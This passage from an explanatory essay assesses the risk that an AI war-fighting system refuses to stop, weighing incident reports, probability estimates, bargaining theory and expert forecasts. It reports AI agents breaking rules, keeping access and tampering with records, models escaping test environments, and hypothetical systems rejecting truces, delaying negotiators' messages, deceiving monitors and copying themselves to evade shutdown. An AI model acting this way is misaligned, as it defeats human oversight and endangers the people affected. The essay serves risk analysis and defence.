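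### Signs that nobody reports

Outsiders may also not hear about warning signs because the people who saw them kept quiet. Willison notes that Google knew about the Gemini intrusions in July but disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reason was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. In September, three researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

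Proposed legislation would fill only part of this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain events, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that the requirement excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Most of the evidence in this area, including the shutdown experiments, comes from such tests. The exclusion has a purpose, since developers might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result.

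Companies also use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can examine them. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company didn't plan to release. Axios took the company's risk report as a sign that Anthropic finds its models' capabilities and risks hard to understand. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping their test environments during internal testing. A source described "a lot of real concern" among researchers inside the AI companies.

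This suggests that the public record lags behind what the companies have seen, though it doesn't show that any of these models wanted to win a war. Armed forces are even more secretive, and would have good reason to hide from an enemy that their main weapon might not obey them. An assessor without access to internal incident records should treat the absence of reported incidents as very weak evidence that none have occurred.

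### Signs specific to this scenario

Almost any misaligned system would show most of the signs in the first table. The ExploitGym agents broke rules, kept access and tampered with records, apparently to get a good score. A model trying to avoid retraining might do the same.

Behaviour that consistently favours victory suggests that a system has adopted winning as an aim. Such a system might resist a ceasefire most when it is ahead, yet readily abandon a civilian project. Its reports might underrate truces and overrate attacks. It might also treat its own side's peace efforts as a threat, for example by delaying messages from negotiators or asking to monitor them. During a truce, it might propose patrols and tests of enemy defences that are likely to provoke a response. There is no public evidence of a real military system doing any of these things.

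A sign is strong evidence that a misaligned system aims to win the conflict if it is common among systems with that aim and rare among other misaligned systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators know that a system is misaligned and think there is a 10% chance that it has this aim. If they find that it has kept old passwords, which they would expect from 50% of systems with the aim and 40% of other misaligned systems, the probability rises only to about 12%. If they instead find forecasts slanted towards fighting, which they would expect from 50% and 2% respectively, it rises to about 74%.

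The remedy depends on what the system is aiming for. Changing how developers score responses to stop orders might correct a system that seeks reward, while one that has learned the role of a fanatical warrior may need a different kind of training. But commanders shouldn't wait to learn the aim before disarming a system that deceives its monitors, because such a system is unsafe to arm whatever its aim.

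## Judging how likely it is, compared with other ways of losing control

No published forecast seems to estimate the probability of the "Terminator" scenario, in which a war-fighting system won't stop. Forecasters have estimated the chance that AI takes over by any route, and researchers have graded the evidence for some of the behaviour involved. An assessor can still build a rough estimate from the five links, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The exercise is therefore mostly useful for finding out which unknowns matter.

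### Multiplying the five links

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier links hold. For example, the figure for the second link is the chance that a system takes winning as its own objective, given that a state has used it to fight a war. The figures are invented for illustration and cover the whole world over the next ten years. The two columns show different estimates that two reasonable people could hold.

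| Link | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A state gives a very capable AI system a war-fighting job | 50% | 80% |
| The system takes winning as its own objective | 10% | 40% |
| It carries that aim past its authority | 30% | 60% |
| It has the access to act | 30% | 60% |
| Nobody stops it | 30% | 60% |
| **All five** | **0.14%** | **6.9%** |

The low estimate is about 1 in 740 and the high one about 1 in 14. The second link accounts for more of the gap than any other. Raising it from 10% to 40% while keeping the other low estimates quadruples the result, to 0.54%. Raising the third, fourth or fifth link to its high estimate instead only doubles the result, and raising the first adds 60%. Evidence for the second link is also thin. Experiments on reward seeking and emergent misalignment make it plausible, but nobody has published a test of whether training a leading model to fight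 makes it keep victory as a goal.

Cutting the probability of any one link to a tenth cuts the total probability to a tenth, so the most uncertain link isn't necessarily the best one to work on. A government can probably keep a system away from weapons more reliably than it can determine the system's goals. In the high estimate, lowering the probability of access to weapons from 60% to 6% lowers the total from 6.9% to 0.69%.

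An assessor can estimate the risk from a particular system better than a forecaster can, because inspecting the system shows whether some of the links hold. If a state has already put the system in charge of weapons, the first and fourth links are certain, which raises the low estimate to 0.9% and the high one to 14%.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the links' probabilities can give too low an answer when the links share a cause. Suppose half of all wars are rushed and half are careful, and the third, fourth and fifth links each have a 50% chance of holding in a rushed war and a 10% chance in a careful one. The chance that all three hold is 12.5% in a rushed war and 0.1% in a careful one, which averages 6.3%. Each link averages 30%, as in the low column, and multiplying those averages gives only 2.7%. Using 6.3% instead would raise the low estimate from 0.14% to 0.32%.

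Truly conditional probabilities would avoid the mistake. If a system has exceeded its authority, the war is probably one of the rushed ones, so the chance that the system also has access is 43% rather than 30%. But people tend to consider each link separately and use its average probability. Shared causes can also make the combined probability lower than the product of the averages. If commanders connect weapons only to systems that have passed demanding tests, the systems with access will be less likely than average to have the wrong aim.

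A scenario also tends to look less likely when it is divided into more steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 70% chance gets 17% for the whole scenario. If they split every step in two and still give each part 70%, they get 3%, although the scenario hasn't changed.

The risk of a failure can grow with the number of systems deployed. Suppose the last four links in the low column describe a single system, giving each deployed system a 0.27% chance of going wrong. If states deployed 20 unrelated systems, the chance that at least one would go wrong would be about 5%, or 2.6% after allowing for the even chance that no state deploys any. With 20 copies of the same model, the chance of any failure would be lower, but a failure could involve all of them.

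The total also combines very different outcomes. The five links cover both a system that shells a town for two days after a truce and one that seizes a country's nuclear weapons. The first is surely much more likely, so an assessor should estimate the two separately.

Finally, the product covers only one route to losing control. If the "Terminator" scenario had a 1% chance and all other routes combined had a 10% chance, preventing the scenario would leave most of the danger in place. It might not remove the full 1%, because a misaligned system that nobody connected to weapons might achieve its goals another way.

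### Four other routes

| Route | How the bad objective arises | How soon access exists | How visible it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-fighting system won't stop | Training or orders that favour winning | When commanders connect it to weapons or networks | Artillery is obvious, but cyberattacks and slanted advice aren't | Laboratory results, no known battlefield case |
| Misaligned system inside an AI company | Accidents of training | Already | The company has logs, but outsiders see little | Real break-ins during tests |
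| Gradual handover of decisions | It doesn't need one | It grows with each decision people hand over | People see each step but may miss the total | Cases of over-reliance |
| Human-led seizure of power | A person already has it | When a leader controls a strong enough system | The plotters hide it until they act | Many coups, none known that relied on advanced AI |
| Accidental escalation between obedient systems | It doesn't need one | When both sides automate their responses | Obvious within minutes, though the cause may not be | Accidents with automated weapons, no known war |

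The company route has the best evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test, and Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

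The models in these runs were told to hack and hacked too widely, but they weren't trying to take over anything. A military cyber agent might make the same mistake, so the evidence for the company route also partly supports the "Terminator" scenario.

The four incidents also show how hard it can be for a company to find out what its own models have done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts that METR had asked to see. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A defence ministry would need similar records and the willingness to search them, and it might be less likely to invite requests from outsiders.

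People could gradually hand over control to AI even if no system were misaligned. In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, the researcher Alex de Waal recounts a talk in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried that models might "accidentally take over the world". Altman imagined people in authority, up to the president, relying on a model so heavily that they couldn't make decisions without it. De Waal thinks society has already handed itself over to the AI companies and their political allies, rather than to the technology.

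Gradual handover during a war could help bring about the "Terminator" scenario. On its own, gradual handover is slower and easier to reverse than that scenario. A state that notices the problem while it still has trained staff can take back control of decisions, and an obedient system will let it.

A human-led seizure of power does not need the second link, since the system does what its leader wants, and that makes it more likely in one respect. A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and obedient machines would remove much of that need. A system that obeys every order from its commander is safe from the "Terminator" scenario but very useful for a coup. Training it to obey the lawful government, and not just whoever controls it, would help with both problems, but the system would then have to judge who the lawful government is.

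Accidental escalation requires the least advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists possible causes, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, fast-moving combat and systems that bypass the points where people would normally pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could both overrate their chances and choose to fight. Leaders could also be quick to launch if they feared, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find and destroy their hidden nuclear forces.

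This seems more likely than the "Terminator" scenario with today's systems, because it needs only automation and bad luck. But it is also easier to end, since systems that follow orders will stop if the order arrives in time.

### Why war might make loss of control likelier

The "Terminator" scenario is more plausible than the company route in one respect, because somebody gives the system weapons on purpose. The Sociable reports that RAND, a US think tank, examined three extinction scenarios in May 2025, including a nuclear war. RAND concluded that AI was then unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could do considerable damage if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A war-fighting system could meet all three conditions as part of its job, at least against the enemy, whereas a misaligned office assistant would have to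 bring about most of them itself.

CNAS gives reasons to expect misalignment to be more common in national security work, as well as more harmful. A hidden flaw in a model's aims is most likely to appear in unfamiliar conditions, and wars are full of situations that no training exercise included. An enemy will also try to create such situations. Making a model more capable fixes ordinary unreliability but not misalignment, because a model that has learned the wrong aim will then achieve it more often.

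Secrecy and rivalry make the later links more likely. Outside researchers can't examine a weapon as freely as a chatbot, so armed forces have fewer chances to learn about a fault. If each side believes the other is about to deploy a stronger system, neither will want to withdraw its own because of a suspicious log entry. CNAS expects the pressure to loosen restrictions to grow as models improve, since a planning system is more useful when connected to command systems, and a hacking system when it has direct internet access.

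### Why it might be less likely

Many military systems are much narrower than a general-purpose model. Software that guides a missile or sorts radar tracks doesn't represent concepts such as a ceasefire or plan beyond its task. Militaries can also keep their systems on isolated networks, log every command and divide the work among programs that each have information about only part of the war. This is a strong argument that the weapons armed forces use now won't come to treat winning a war as their role, but it is weaker for the scenario, which assumes a state has given a very capable system a broad job. A state that wanted all the advantages of a superintelligence would have to give up some of that narrowness.

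A better argument for thinking this scenario unlikely is that a capable misaligned system doesn't need a war. If it can outwit the people in charge, it can steal money, copy itself or influence the training of the next model. A patient system might prefer to do these things in peacetime, because during a war an enemy is trying to destroy its servers and people on both sides are watching for unusual behaviour. This argument applies best to systems whose aims have nothing to do with war, since one that has specifically learned to pursue victory may have no use for quieter methods.

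Timing also makes loss of control more likely to start inside an AI company than in a military. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a model with a serious flaw will usually have had time to act on it there before a military uses the model. Companies also run their models every day, while large wars are rare. Neither point would apply to a flaw that appears only after a defence ministry has trained the model further.

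The company route seems the most likely way for people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence. The "Terminator" scenario seems closer to it in likelihood for smaller disasters, such as a system breaking a truce, because a single mistaken attack can kill many people before anybody intervenes.

### Cyber operations and AI research

A CNAS working paper reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It describes the risk from misalignment as most acute in models that can conduct cyber operations or AI research, neither of which involves firing weapons, because failures in those areas may be hard or impossible to undo.

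A model could use its cyber abilities to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, and its operators would lose most of their power to change it or shut it down. CNAS thinks this risk depends on the model's skill, its internet connection, its isolation from other machines and whether the defences match its abilities. As recently as 2025, CNAS didn't consider the problem pressing. It thinks national security agencies may face it first, since they are the most likely to deploy the models best at offensive hacking.

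Using AI to do AI research is dangerous because a flaw in one model could spread through every later generation. Developers increasingly use models to write training data, adjust rewards and evaluate successors, which gives a model roughly the position of a trusted insider. A misaligned model could produce data that reinforces its own tendencies, plant a backdoor or overlook a problem in its successor.

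The ability to copy itself or to help train its replacement could let a war-fighting system turn a limited version of the "Terminator" scenario into a permanent one. A system that fights on after a ceasefire is a local problem as long as its commanders can stop it by switching off its servers. That won't work if it has copied itself elsewhere, and if it has helped to train its replacement, the replacement may share its attachment to victory. When assessing such a system, whether it can reach the internet or the training of other models may therefore matter more than whether it controls missiles.

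CNAS published its judgement in March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and most of the other public incidents, and later events have supported the part about hacking. AI systems have also improved quickly at AI research and development. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

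### Would the two sides make a deal?

Even if a system and its commanders want different things, they might not fight. Most conflicts end in a deal, because both sides lose something by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this would hold between people and AI systems. He uses the bargaining model of war, a standard political science theory associated with James Fearon.

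In this model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability *p*, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so both sides can always do better by sharing what the war would have destroyed. If *p* is 50% and *d* is 20%, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 and B the rest.

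Wars happen when something prevents the deal. Goldstein thinks three obstacles would be unusually large between AI systems and people.

Two sides might fight rather than settle because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chances at 70%, B puts its own at 60%, and fighting would destroy a fifth of a pot worth 1, they expect 0.56 and 0.48 from fighting. These add up to more than 1, so no division of the pot can satisfy both. Such disagreement could arise because AI abilities are hard to measure, there is no history of such wars to learn from, and people may assume that a machine could never beat them.

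Another is a shift in power. Suppose people and their AI systems are dividing a pot worth 1 each year. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% next year, and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot in both years. Fighting now is worth 0.64 a year to them, or 1.28 in total. Waiting is worth at most 1.16, because they can get no more than 1 this year, and only 0.16 next year if the AI then concedes just what they could win by fighting. Even if the AI gave up everything this year, it couldn't persuade them to wait, because it couldn't commit to being as generous later. Goldstein points out that an off switch causes the same difficulty, since agreeing to one makes the AI weaker in every later dispute.

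The third obstacle is a lack of obvious limits on the fighting. Human enemies have limited their wars by sparing each other's cities, stopping at a coastline or not using gas, often without a formal agreement. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

The model describes the decision to go to war, but it can also explain how a system could reject a truce. Suppose a truce would give its side 45% of the disputed territory. The government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning and that further fighting would destroy a fifth of what it is fighting for, so it values continuing at 40% of the territory and accepts the truce. A system that agrees about the odds but has learned to value only victory and ignore the destruction would value continuing at 50%. It would reject the truce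 without being any more aggressive or optimistic than the government.

A system that fully shares the government's aims could also reject the truce. If it counts the destruction but puts the chance of victory at 70%, it values fighting on at 0.56. Better communication might resolve this disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve one with a system that gives the damage no weight. Commanders should therefore ask a system to state its forecast and its estimate of the damage separately.

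Goldstein says his analysis covers only AI with roughly human-level power. A system far stronger than humanity might have as little reason to bargain with us as people have to bargain with ants. The theory is therefore more useful for the first war-fighting systems that could resist their commanders than for a superintelligence. It also assumes that the two sides can divide what they want, but a system that cares only about whether its side wins may see no value in a partial victory.

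Two of his remedies, measuring military abilities better and limiting how fast they grow, would help in any version of the scenario. He also suggests giving AI systems political rights or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, but neither would be much use to a system that wants its country to win a war.

### Do wars start for political reasons?

Four researchers at RAND, led by Zachary Burdette, doubt that AI will cause a major war at all. They set out their case in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. RAND's summary lists the six ways:

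- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining that advantage.
- AI makes aggression cheaper in lives and money.
- AI causes upheaval at home, and leaders look for an enemy abroad.
- An AI system takes military action by accident or after a loss of control.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

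Burdette and his colleagues consider each of these unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. The World Peace Foundation quotes their conclusion that decisions to start wars are "fundamentally about politics, not technology". De Waal replies that this may be true, but any risk above zero is cause for alarm. He is right that a small chance of nuclear war is worth worrying about, but he doesn't show that the chance is larger than Burdette and his colleagues think.

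Their argument applies mostly to the first link. Politicians can start a war for the usual reasons and then give an AI system the job of fighting it, so the "Terminator" scenario doesn't need AI to start one. As far as anyone knows, politicians started the Iran war for such reasons, and US forces used AI to help choose targets from the first day. If Burdette and his colleagues are right, there will be fewer wars in which the scenario could happen, but the other four links will be about as likely as before.

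The political argument is also weakest at the end of a war. Leaders can avoid escalation only if their forces follow orders, and in this scenario one side's forces don't. But the enemy's leaders can still choose restraint. If the government that lost control of its system admits it quickly and credibly, they may hold their fire or even help destroy the system, which could keep the damage small even after the technical safeguards have failed.

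AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also predicts that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. That prediction is reasonable for current arsenals, but it doesn't cover a conventional war that an AI system prolongs until a frightened human leader decides to use nuclear weapons.

### What reviewers have concluded

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the broadest review of the experimental evidence and graded the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves and survive on their own was contradictory. The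 evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running.

These grades are hard to turn into probabilities for the five links. The review didn't examine how the properties might combine, and it left out gradual handover. It may also have favoured striking results, since it chose studies partly for their influence. The models it covered are now well over a year old, and Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about them doesn't rule anything out for stronger models. They also suspect that the most dangerous abilities may never be tested realistically, because doing so would be irresponsible. This problem is especially severe here, since nobody can ethically start a war to see whether a system will stop.

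Stix and colleagues deliberately avoid numbers and don't estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios. But they think a society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. After that, they consider it highly likely that a threat would eventually appear. Even if alignment were solved, ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control.

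METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

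That makes the reassurance rather short-lived, since the abilities are growing quickly. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The October review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

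Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers some support for ranking the company route first. It rates catastrophic harm from outside use of Anthropic's models as less likely than harm from use inside the company, and military customers would presumably count as outside users. But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's three threat models are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None is specifically about fighting a war, and a model that a defence ministry has retrained might behave differently from the ones Anthropic assessed.

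### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, once named control of the military as a central example of AI influence. In Toronto in November, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026). Even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen would be against the US military.

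Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His estimate for three years is close to 50% if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so he seems to expect the annual risk to grow, though his assumption about the companies may explain part of the difference.

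In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires such a system, the two one-year figures together imply that the system would take over roughly 30% of the time, though this is a rough inference because the figures may rest on different assumptions.

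His forecast is broader than the "Terminator" scenario because it includes every route to a takeover. His main worry, as Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people couldn't compete with, so his concern doesn't depend on a war. But the forecast leaves out disasters that fall short of a takeover, such as a system breaking a ceasefire and killing 10,000 people before engineers shut it down.

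For someone who accepts the 10% figure, the chance that a war-fighting system takes over the world within the year is therefore at most 10%, and it must be lower if other routes to takeover are possible. The figure does not limit the chance of a broken ceasefire.

Others would set a much lower upper limit on the probability. De Waal calls rogue superintelligent AI an improbable threat and thinks the people who control the technology are more dangerous. Burdette and his colleagues place far more trust in human oversight than Christiano does, though they were writing about the causes of war, not takeover.

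Better data probably won't settle the disagreement soon. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to seize control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She thinks it is hard to set confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. The ten-year figures in the table of five links are much less certain than estimates for the next few months.
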